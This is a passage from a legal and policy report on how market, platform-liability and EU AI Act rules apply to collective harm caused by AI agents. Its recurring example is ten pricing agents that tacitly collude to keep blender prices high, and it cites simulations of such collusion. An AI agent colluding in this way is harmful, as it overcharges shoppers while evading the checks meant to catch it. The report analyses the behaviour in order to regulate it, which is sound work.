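Reporting is the duty that fits collective harm least well. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation obliges exchanges and trading firms to report orders that they suspect of being insider dealing or manipulation, including cancelled ones. Britain, which kept the rule after leaving the EU, receives several thousand such reports a year. These reports could expose a manipulator like Sarao, but a dealer who stopped buying on 6 May would have had nothing to report, because nobody suspected anyone of wrongdoing. MiFID II covers some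 of these cases by obliging exchanges to tell their regulator about disorderly trading conditions, whoever is to blame. A similar rule for the online marketplace would require the company to report that ten prices had risen together, without having to accuse a seller.

### Knight Capital

The broker's duty had its first serious test on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, had installed new software on the servers that sent out its orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched that function on.

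When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had gone through. It was supposed to handle 212 customer orders, but in 45 minutes it made about four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue by outside investors within days.

Before trading began, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. Knight also had no control that compared its total position with its capital and stopped its orders when the position grew too large. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under Rule 15c3-5.

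The case was straightforward because one firm had made a clear mistake that could be traced in the records. Other traders were hurt as well. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. But most of Knight's loss went to the people on the other side of its trades, and exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight therefore paid for its carelessness mainly through trading losses, and the fine added little. If a hundred firms had each lost control of a hundredth as many orders, the market might have suffered about as much, but the SEC would have had to bring a hundred cases.

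### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The CFTC assembled the E-mini's records in a few weeks because the contract trades in one place. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own data formats, so a dedicated SEC team needed three months to build a single database. Berman said he could have given his speech months earlier if a shared record had existed.

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the industry's plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024. The system tracks each order for shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives it to its execution or cancellation, including every change and every exchange it passes through. Each firm that handles the order gives it an identifier, and the central database links these identifiers into one chain. Lawyers have proposed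 a similar record of hand-offs between AI agents, but exchanges and brokers are required by law to supply theirs.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated that the database would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, and cuts reduced that to about $156 million for 2026, or roughly a dollar per million events at 2024's volume.

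Even so, the trail doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the E-mini, where the Flash Crash began. That contract belongs to a different regulator. Firms send in a day's records by the following morning, so the trail can help trace a failure but not stop one. The precision of firms' clocks also limits what the trail can prove. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that under rules the SEC proposed in November, most firms' clocks must stay within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' records could then disagree by up to a tenth of a second, while trading software can react in a thousandth of that time. An investigator could see that both firms sold, but perhaps not which sold first.

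The trail once held customers' names and addresses as well. Critics said this would help hackers and let the government watch people without a warrant, and in January 2026 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect this information. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they must ask the broker for the customer's identity. Under a different rule, anyone who trades two million shares or $20 million worth in a day must identify themselves to the SEC, which gives them a number that goes to every broker they use. A platform for agents could likewise demand verified ownership only from those who run agents on a large scale.

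Paying for the Consolidated Audit Trail has caused more trouble than its technology. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the SEC's method of dividing the cost. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the court left the system in place. The main flaw, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, was that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement, under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge on a trade.

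Within about a week, the American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that method too. SIFMA, a larger industry body, asked the court for permission to support them and their request to suspend the order (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's power to require the trail at all.

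In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wrote to the exchanges' committee that fundamental changes should be made to the Consolidated Audit Trail (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would pay (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are open until 25 January 2027.

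If the change goes through, one public body will be accountable for the record and its cost, and nobody will be able to sue over how that cost is divided. But the record will depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Sixteen years after the crash, the industry broadly accepts that someone should keep a shared record but still disagrees about who should pay for it. A marketplace that asked ten sellers to fund a common log could expect a similar dispute on a smaller scale.

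### Businesses that supervise their customers

American law makes exchanges "self-regulatory organisations" that write and enforce rules for their own members under the SEC's supervision. They are also companies with shareholders, and they earn fees from trades, market data and fast connections, so the firms they may need to slow down or punish are often their best customers.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never used odd eighths of a dollar when they quoted prices for many leading shares. Without odd eighths, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents, when it could have been as small as 12.5 cents. That gap cost a customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at least $250, instead of as little as $125.

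The dealers' association, which owned Nasdaq and supervised the dealers, had done little about it. In 1996 the association settled with the SEC and had to build an audit trail, a forerunner of the present one. The dealers later paid customers about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

This affair is the closest parallel in the history of exchanges to the kitchen appliance sellers. In both cases, prices stayed too high without a crash, and outsiders spotted the pattern before the supervisor acted on it. The big difference is that investigators found dealers had phoned to complain to colleagues who broke the convention, so lawyers could argue that there was an agreement. Ten agents that only watch one another's prices make no such calls, and without that evidence the customers might not have won the billion they received.

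Competition between exchanges makes the conflict worse, since an exchange that halts trading early may lose business to one that doesn't. The price-limit bands remove much of this problem because all the exchanges apply the same bands, under a plan the SEC approved in advance, and none gains by staying open.

Exchanges seldom pay when they get these decisions wrong. American courts give them absolute immunity from private damages claims over their regulatory work, reasoning that the government would otherwise have to do it. In 2005, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by an investment fund that had lost money when Nasdaq cancelled trades.

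The immunity doesn't cover an exchange's commercial business. In 2017 the same court allowed investors to sue several exchanges for selling faster data and connections to high-frequency traders. The line between business and regulation can be hard to draw. After Nasdaq's software failed during Facebook's first day of trading in 2012, a judge held that the exchange was immune for deciding not to halt trading but not for the design of its software. Nasdaq set up a fund of up to $62 million for its members' losses, but the bank UBS alone put its loss at more than $350 million.

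A sensible argument for the immunity is that an exchange has seconds to decide on a halt and would wait too long if every mistaken one brought a lawsuit. But an immune exchange pays no damages for failing to halt, so it lacks the incentive that Hirschoff and Calabresi wanted to give the party best placed to prevent a harm. Regulators make up for this with detailed orders and occasional fines, such as Nasdaq's $10 million fine over Facebook.

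These rules offered little to investors who lost money in the Flash Crash. Exchanges cancelled trades beyond the 60% threshold, but the other investors had to bear their losses, and the people who had bought from them kept the gains. Penalties like Knight's go to the government. The rules are good at limiting disorder and punishing firms that cause it through carelessness or fraud, but they don't require anyone to compensate investors when no one is at fault.

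### What platforms for agents lack

A stock exchange is a federated setting, in which each firm governs its own software under shared rules backed by extensive law. The sellers' marketplace has a little of this legal backing, and Moltbook, the social network for agents, has almost none.

Every order on an exchange goes through a broker that is responsible for it and could lose its licence. The exchange can cut off the broker if a customer's software misbehaves, so the broker has a strong reason to check the customer. The marketplace company knows its sellers, but their agents change prices without going through an intermediary. The company could create one by accepting price changes only through approved vendors and requiring them to run checks like a broker's. Cutting off an account achieves very little on Moltbook, where one person could register a million agents with a simple script.

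Orders are also easy to check because each consists of a few fixed items, such as the share, quantity and price. A program can reject an absurd order in millionths of a second. A price on the marketplace is just as simple. But agents that negotiate, delegate work or give advice exchange ordinary language, and no filter can screen out unreasonable sentences as reliably.

The E-mini's exchange could stop the fall in futures by itself because nobody could trade the contract anywhere else. Share trading is spread across many exchanges, and stopping them all together took a joint plan under the SEC's authority. If the marketplace suspends ten pricing agents, the same agents may carry on at a rival marketplace or on the sellers' own websites, and no authority can order all of those to pause. A marketplace that suspends an innocent seller also can't claim an exchange's immunity, though its contract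 may protect it.

Even with all these powers, the marketplace's circuit breakers would miss slow price increases because they are designed to catch fast ones. A price-limit band is based on the average price over the past five minutes, so the band rises with a price that increases gradually. If the ten agents raise their prices by 1% a day, a blender costs 35% more after 30 days without triggering a breaker. Catching that increase would require comparing the price with what the blender costs to make, or with its price in a market without pricing agents, and exchanges have never needed to make comparisons like these.

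A halt also does little harm on an exchange, where most investors can wait five minutes to sell a share. It would probably do little harm on the marketplace too, since prices could stay at yesterday's level. But in the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, the harm came from agents that didn't move a routine appointment when they should have, and a pause would have kept the urgent patients waiting even longer.

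## What happened when the law shielded content platforms or made them answer for what users do?

Unlike a stock exchange, a social network or online marketplace accepts text and pictures from almost anyone, in quantities nobody could read. Intermediary liability rules determine when such a service is legally responsible for what its users do. Legislators have tried three main versions since the 1990s. American law mostly makes the service immune, while European law removes the immunity once the service knows about something illegal. Since 2023, the largest services in the EU have also had to manage risks that arise from the service as a whole. This third version is the closest precedent for harm that AI agents cause together.

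### Immunity, whatever the platform knows

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an anonymous post that accused a brokerage firm of fraud, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A competitor that didn't review posts had won a similar case four years earlier. After the two rulings, the legally safest policy for an online service was not to review posts.

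Congress reversed this in 1996. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, and a site that removes material in good faith is also protected. These protections don't apply to federal criminal law or copyright.

A case against America Online, then a leading internet provider, showed how far the immunity went. In 1995 someone posted an advertisement on its service for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisement gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Strangers called him with threats, at one point every two minutes. He complained, and the company deleted the advertisement, but new ones appeared. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that the company was immune even after he had told it about the posts. The judges reasoned that services would otherwise delete whatever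 anyone complained about.

If a post earns a site one cent but has a 1% chance of costing it $1,000 in damages, keeping the post costs the site $10 on average. The site therefore deletes it, even though 99 in 100 such posts are lawful.

Immunity gives a site no legal reason to be careful. Large sites remove a lot of material anyway because users and advertisers would otherwise leave, but that motive is weak when the victim isn't a customer. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and by Herrick's account about 1,100 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. He and others complained to Grindr around 100 times. A federal appeals court dismissed most of his claims in 2019 because of Section 230.

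Some courts have since refused immunity for a platform's own design. In 2021 one allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after a car crash killed their sons. In 2024 another held that TikTok could be sued for recommending videos of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. A third court reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 case against Facebook, so American law on ranking algorithms is unsettled. The sellers' marketplace could probably claim immunity if shoppers sued it for displaying ten high prices. Its claim would be weaker if its own ranking or pricing tools had helped to keep those prices high.

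### The exception for sex trafficking

Congress narrowed Section 230 in April 2018 with a law known as FOSTA. The law allowed more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and it made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist, a classified ads site, closed its whole personals section within two days of the Senate's vote. Most people using the section were looking for dates, but the company said it couldn't take the risk.

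FOSTA did less for prosecutors than its sponsors had hoped. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, because other laws already worked. The FBI had seized Backpage, the best-known site for such advertisements, days before the president signed FOSTA. Afterwards the trade spread to more sites, many of them hosted abroad, and investigators found it harder to collect evidence.

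Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, surveyed about 100 people who sold sex online. In its 2020 report, 72% said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group opposed the law, and its respondents weren't a random sample. Backpage also disappeared in the same month, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Still, Craigslist's decision is clear evidence of how a platform can react to a serious but vaguely defined liability. A marketplace in that position might ban every outside pricing agent. Some sellers would then move to their own websites, beyond the marketplace's control.

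### Immunity until somebody complains

The EU chose a compromise in 2000 and kept it in the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA). Articles 4 and 5 protect services that only carry data or copy it temporarily. Article 6 protects a host, a service that stores what users post, provided it doesn't know that an item is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose this protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material, whereas moderating content exposed Prodigy to liability. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users do.

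Article 16 requires every host to give people an easy way to report illegal items. The report should explain why the item is illegal and give its exact location. If a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal study, it is considered to know about the item once it receives the report, and it can be liable if it does nothing.

Even basic reporting and complaint systems have needed enforcement. Meta did not make binding commitments to make these systems easily accessible on Facebook and Instagram until November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

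Most of the data on mistaken reports comes from American copyright law, which has used a similar system since 1998. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. In about 4% of the requests, which would be about 4.5 million across the whole set, the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% were open to some doubt, for example because the material might have been fair use.

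YouTube reports that Content ID, its tool for matching uploaded videos to copyrighted works, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them and won 60% of those disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims were wrong. That is about 0.3% of the total, but nobody knows how many other uploaders had a good case and didn't dispute the claim. YouTube also found that more than 8% of the videos reported through its public form were targets of abusive requests. The DSA tries to limit such errors. Hosts must give reasons for a removal, and most platforms must let users appeal and must suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded reports.

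A December 2025 ruling goes beyond the notice system. In August 2018, someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely claiming that a woman was offering sexual services and including her photos and phone number (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Under the hosting exemption, removing the ad that quickly would normally have protected the company from liability, and a Romanian appeal court had ruled for Russmedia on that basis (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

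The Court of Justice held instead that Russmedia was responsible for personal data in the advertisements it published and couldn't use the exemption to avoid data protection law. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) notes that the ruling departs from long-standing case law and requires marketplaces to check advertisements before publication. They must look for sensitive data and establish whether the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent.

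Checking the advertisement in advance would have protected the woman, but removing it quickly did not. Such checks could be expensive, and Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether smaller companies, or platforms with huge numbers of advertisements, can carry them out. The ruling also concerns a single unlawful item with a single victim. A marketplace could verify the identity of all ten sellers and approve each price in advance without finding anything wrong.

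### Managing the risks of the whole service

Articles 34 to 37 of the DSA cover each service as a whole rather than individual items. They apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services. Its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* includes AliExpress, with 104.3 million users, and Amazon's store.

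Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires each company to assess the systemic risks that stem from its service's design, its algorithms or how people use the service. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. The company must assess them at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

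The social network X has become a test of the systemic-risk rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. In late 2025 and early 2026, its users could ask the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images and argues that the systemic-risk rules should have helped to prevent it. Each image was itself illegal, so ordinary rules also applied, but an assessment before launch could have caught the problem before there were any images to report.

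After assessing a risk, the company must reduce it by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, such as changing its ranking system or interface. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year. In an emergency, Article 36 lets the Commission require platforms to reassess their risks and respond. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can investigate, publish preliminary findings, hear the company's defence and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

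In the most relevant case so far, the European Commission preliminarily found on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Digital Services Act (DSA). The more a user interacts with one kind of harmless-looking video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the resulting "rabbit holes" of sadness, isolation or body image as a danger to mental health.

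Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One popular type shows what somebody eats in a day. A single video like that does little harm, but hundreds in a row may harm a teenager with an eating disorder. TikTok's software, not the people who made the videos, put the sequence together.

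The Commission's team examined about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, obtained internal documents, and tested the feed from outside. An official said the team hadn't really needed the exact algorithm. The team found that TikTok's own remedies worked poorly, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants recommendations to rely on what users say they want rather than on how long they watch.

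These findings aren't final, and TikTok can still contest them. No court has yet decided how much harm the feed causes or how much of that harm a different design would prevent. Some viewers may seek out such videos because they are already unhappy. Even so, the case shows that a regulator can describe a breach without identifying a particular video or creator as the cause. A regulator would need to do the same in a case about ten compliant pricing agents.

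### The first fines

Newman and Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*, counted 13 preliminary findings under the DSA by June 2026. The table lists some of the main steps up to early December.

| Date | Service | Step | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive |
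| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive features such as infinite scroll |
| May 2026 | Temu | Fine of €200 million | A poor assessment of the risk from illegal goods |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Fine of €550 million | Failure to assess and reduce the same risk |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Harmful sequences of lawful videos |
| December 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding | Weak protection against scam advertisements |

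X's €120 million fine was the first under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and it concerned transparency rather than systemic risk (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), but X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the non-compliance decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Enforcement against a foreign platform can therefore quickly become a diplomatic dispute.

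The European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. An independent testing firm bought goods there as an ordinary customer. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Temu also hadn't properly considered whether its recommendations and its deals with influencers spread illegal goods further. According to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*, an official told reporters that the case was about whether Temu could detect and prevent illegal products, not about "100 or 200"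 of them.

AliExpress relied on one numerical indicator that didn't properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal goods from appearing or reappearing. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) adds that the site had too few moderators for its volume of listings and left some dangerous goods online for weeks after detecting them. Traders got around its checks by listing products in the wrong category. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and pointed to its investment in product safety (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026).

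A marketplace for agents could choose an equally poor indicator. For example, it might truthfully report that its ten pricing agents had exchanged no messages in a year, but agents can collude tacitly without exchanging messages.

Fines are only part of the process. Temu had three months to submit a plan for fixing its assessment. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide. A company that still doesn't comply may face repeated penalties, which may matter more than the original fine. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* notes that Meta takes in $650 million a day, slightly more than the AliExpress fine.

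### What the assessments and audits revealed

The largest platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. A coalition of European civil society groups complained that the reports focused on bad users and bad content, and gave little evidence on how the platforms' own design contributed to the risks. The Commission later made much the same criticism of Temu.

Assessing risks every year hasn't necessarily reduced them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleged that the risk of scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta, which earns money from advertisements, had identified the risk each time. In the Commission's view, however, it had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk or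 to let users report them. Millions of deceptive advertisements had been displayed billions of times. Meta can still reply to the preliminary findings.

Yearly audits should have made this harder. The EU's audit rules, reproduced by Lexaris, call for a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the auditor has missed no misstatements. That standard comes from financial auditing, where people broadly agree on what a correct balance sheet looks like, but there is no agreed measure of how much sad content in a video feed is too much. An auditor can confirm that a company assessed a risk on time but has little basis for judging whether the remedy was adequate. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, although the DSA restricts what other business they can do together.

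Campaigners are more positive about the assessments than this record might suggest. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argues that they are becoming a real tool of accountability. The Commission can compare them with outside evidence, as it did when it called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its services "incomplete and arbitrary". That seems right about enforcement, because a written assessment gives the regulator something definite to test and stops a company from claiming later that it never thought about the problem. These cases show that the Commission can find faults in paperwork and safeguards, but not yet that users suffer less harm as a result.

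Platforms also pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the method for calculating them in the wrong type of legal act. American exchanges and brokers have had a similar dispute over the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail.

### When a marketplace sells other people's goods

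Immunity for speech has protected platforms less when a physical product injures someone. In California, Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller using a made-up name. The battery exploded and burned her badly. The seller, a Hong Kong company, never appeared in court.

A California appeals court ruled in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable to a customer for a defective battery she bought from another seller on its site, even if Amazon had been careful. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. It was perhaps the only company in the supply chain that she could realistically sue, and it could press sellers to offer safer goods. Section 230 didn't protect Amazon, because her claim depended on its part in the sale and not on the words in the listing.

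Other courts have disagreed. The Supreme Court of Texas held in 2021 that Amazon wasn't the seller of a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed, because Amazon had never owned the product. In that case, too, nobody could find the actual seller. But in 2024 a federal safety regulator ruled that Amazon is a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for others, and so must help recall dangerous ones. Amazon challenged that decision in court the following year.

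In 2021, while these cases were under way, Amazon began to pay valid injury and damage claims of up to $1,000 itself, and it told sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry liability insurance. The court cases probably weren't its only reason, but an economist would expect roughly this arrangement from a platform facing liability. Customers get small payments quickly, and the platform uses its contracts to pass larger costs back to the sellers.

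Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a marketplace loses its exemption from consumer law if an average shopper would believe that the marketplace itself was selling the product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies the same test to defective goods. Marketplaces must also collect traders' names, contact details and proof of identity before letting them sell, so that a victim has someone to pursue.

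Unlike Bolger's battery, which was defective, the ten blenders all work, and only their price is wrong. Product cases support making a platform pay when a seller has disappeared, but they don't provide a way to recognise a harm that can't be found in any single sale.

### From users' posts to agents' transactions

Notice works poorly for such harm. A shopper could report that a blender costs too much, but high prices aren't illegal, and there is no offending item to link to. Reports could still help if the platform accepted complaints about patterns, such as ten sellers who always match each other's price cuts. Such a report would start an investigation but wouldn't by itself expose the platform to liability.

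The main argument for immunity is also weaker here. The judges in Zeran's case worried that people would lose the chance to speak, but limiting an agent to one price change a day doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2017, when it said that ordinary price regulation controls conduct, but that a law on how shops describe their prices can restrict speech. The line won't always be so easy to draw, because agents also negotiate, advise and post opinions, as those on Moltbook do, but rules for their transactions needn't cover everything they write.

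Excessive caution would still be a problem. A social network that deletes a lawful post loses a little advertising revenue, but a marketplace that suspends an honest seller often still gets its commission, because the shopper buys the same product from another seller on the site. The marketplace may have even less reason than the social network to protect someone wrongly accused. Sellers would need the explanations and appeals that the DSA already gives users whose posts are removed.

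A duty to manage the whole service transfers much better to marketplaces. TikTok chooses which videos follow one another, and a marketplace chooses how often prices may change, how much sellers can see of each other's prices, and which offer appears first. Johnson and colleagues showed in simulation that the choice of which offer appears first can affect how well sellers' algorithms compete. But TikTok's feed builds the harmful sequence itself, while ten pricing agents may reach high prices on a site that only lists them. The marketplace would then be responsible for failing to prevent a harm, which is harder to prove than causing one.

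A regulator could borrow methods from the Commission's investigation of Temu, which relied partly on mystery shoppers. On the marketplace, the regulator could run a test seller that cuts its price and records how quickly the other agents match it. Repeating the test in many product groups would show where price cuts no longer win customers.

It's unclear whether the DSA already covers such overcharging. The fundamental rights listed in Article 34 include a high level of consumer protection, so the Commission could argue that widespread tacit collusion on Amazon's store is a systemic risk. A platform would reply that prices are a matter for competition law. The fines on marketplaces so far have all concerned illegal or unsafe goods, so neither argument has really been tested.

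The size threshold of 45 million EU users leaves a more definite gap, because a few thousand agents could do serious damage on a platform with hardly any human users. Counting users makes sense for posts, whose harm depends largely on how many people see them. Moltbook's 17,000 owners would fall far below the threshold even if they all lived in the EU. Smaller platforms mostly answer to national authorities, and PPC Land reports that Germany's authority turned only 1.3% of complaints into proceedings in its first full year and issued no fines.

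The process is also slow. The AliExpress case took 28 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. If ten sellers together overcharged shoppers by $100,000 a month over that period, they would collect an extra $2.8 million before the decision. The fine would go to the public budget, as Knight Capital's did.

Shoppers may be able to get a refund under Article 54 of the DSA, which lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaching its duties. They would have to prove that a proper safeguard would have kept prices lower. That is difficult, but easier than proving what one seller's agent contributed, because the marketplace could have tried the safeguard on some products and compared their prices with the rest. According to Martin, TikTok has run this kind of experiment, using about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent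 repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

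## What does the EU AI Act require of each party, and does it reach collective harm?

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms. Another EU law, the AI Act, regulates the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages and works much like the EU's safety rules for toys or lifts. A company must check its product before selling it, keep monitoring it afterwards, and report serious accidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that inspects products already on sale. (These authorities have nothing to do with the surveillance of trading on stock exchanges.)

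The Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), legislators deliberately defined an "AI system" by what it does rather than by its design, and agents fit every part of the definition. When an agent runs on another company's model, the Act applies different rules to the model and to the system built on it.

### Who has duties under the Act

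Under EU law, the company that trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, is the model's provider. A company that offers a finished AI system under its own name, such as a vendor of pricing agents, is the provider of that system. The ten sellers are deployers, and a seller that builds its own agent is also a provider.

The marketplace company has no such role. The Act uses the word "operator", but the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers only providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The company has duties for its own AI tools, such as a ranking algorithm, but the Act doesn't require it to monitor the ten pricing agents. This is a serious omission, since no other party can see all the prices and sales.

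People who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers either, so many of the 17,000 people behind the agents on Moltbook probably have no duties under the Act.

| Party | Main duties | Which AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents (Article 55) | The most capable general-purpose models |
| System provider | Manage foreseeable risks, monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents (Articles 9, 72 and 73) | High-risk systems |
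| Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs, suspend use if it presents a risk (Article 26) | High-risk systems |
| Public authority | Investigate, and order changes even to a system that complies (Articles 79 and 82) | Mainly high-risk systems |

### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to Nannini and colleagues, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. Developers must test such models, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and protect the models from cyberattacks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI.

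A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, or show the Commission that another method is adequate. Nugteren notes that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate, and that it mentions techniques for making groups of agents safe.

This duty is weaker than a duty to prevent collective harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that every developer must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tacit collusion on prices isn't one of them, so a developer has to treat it as a systemic risk only if it meets the Act's general test. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU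 market significantly and be able to spread widely.

A developer could plausibly argue that high blender prices fail this test, because German petrol stations raised their margins using software without a language model. In simulations by Keppo and colleagues, pairing a larger model with a smaller one also kept prices almost as high as pairing two equal agents. The Commission could reply that advanced models let collusion spread much more easily, because sellers no longer need specialised software.

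Even if a developer accepts that the risk is systemic, its obligations are unclear. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that the Code gives no guidance on reducing risks that arise only between agents, or on whether model developers are responsible for them. A developer could at least let copies of its model compete in a simulated shop, as Fish and colleagues did. That test would be useful for a market where most sellers use the same model, but less useful where ten sellers use models from four companies.

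### Why most pricing agents escape the stricter rules

The other duties in the table depend mainly on whether a system is "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and the administration of justice. Annex III covers software that prices life and health insurance, but not software that prices kitchen appliances.

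In Nannini and colleagues' comparison of common types of agent, one that screens job applicants is high-risk. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds usually isn't, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Sales agents mainly have to meet transparency rules, which require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content. Telling shoppers that the ten pricing agents are software would not lower the price of the blenders.

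### What would happen if pricing agents were high-risk

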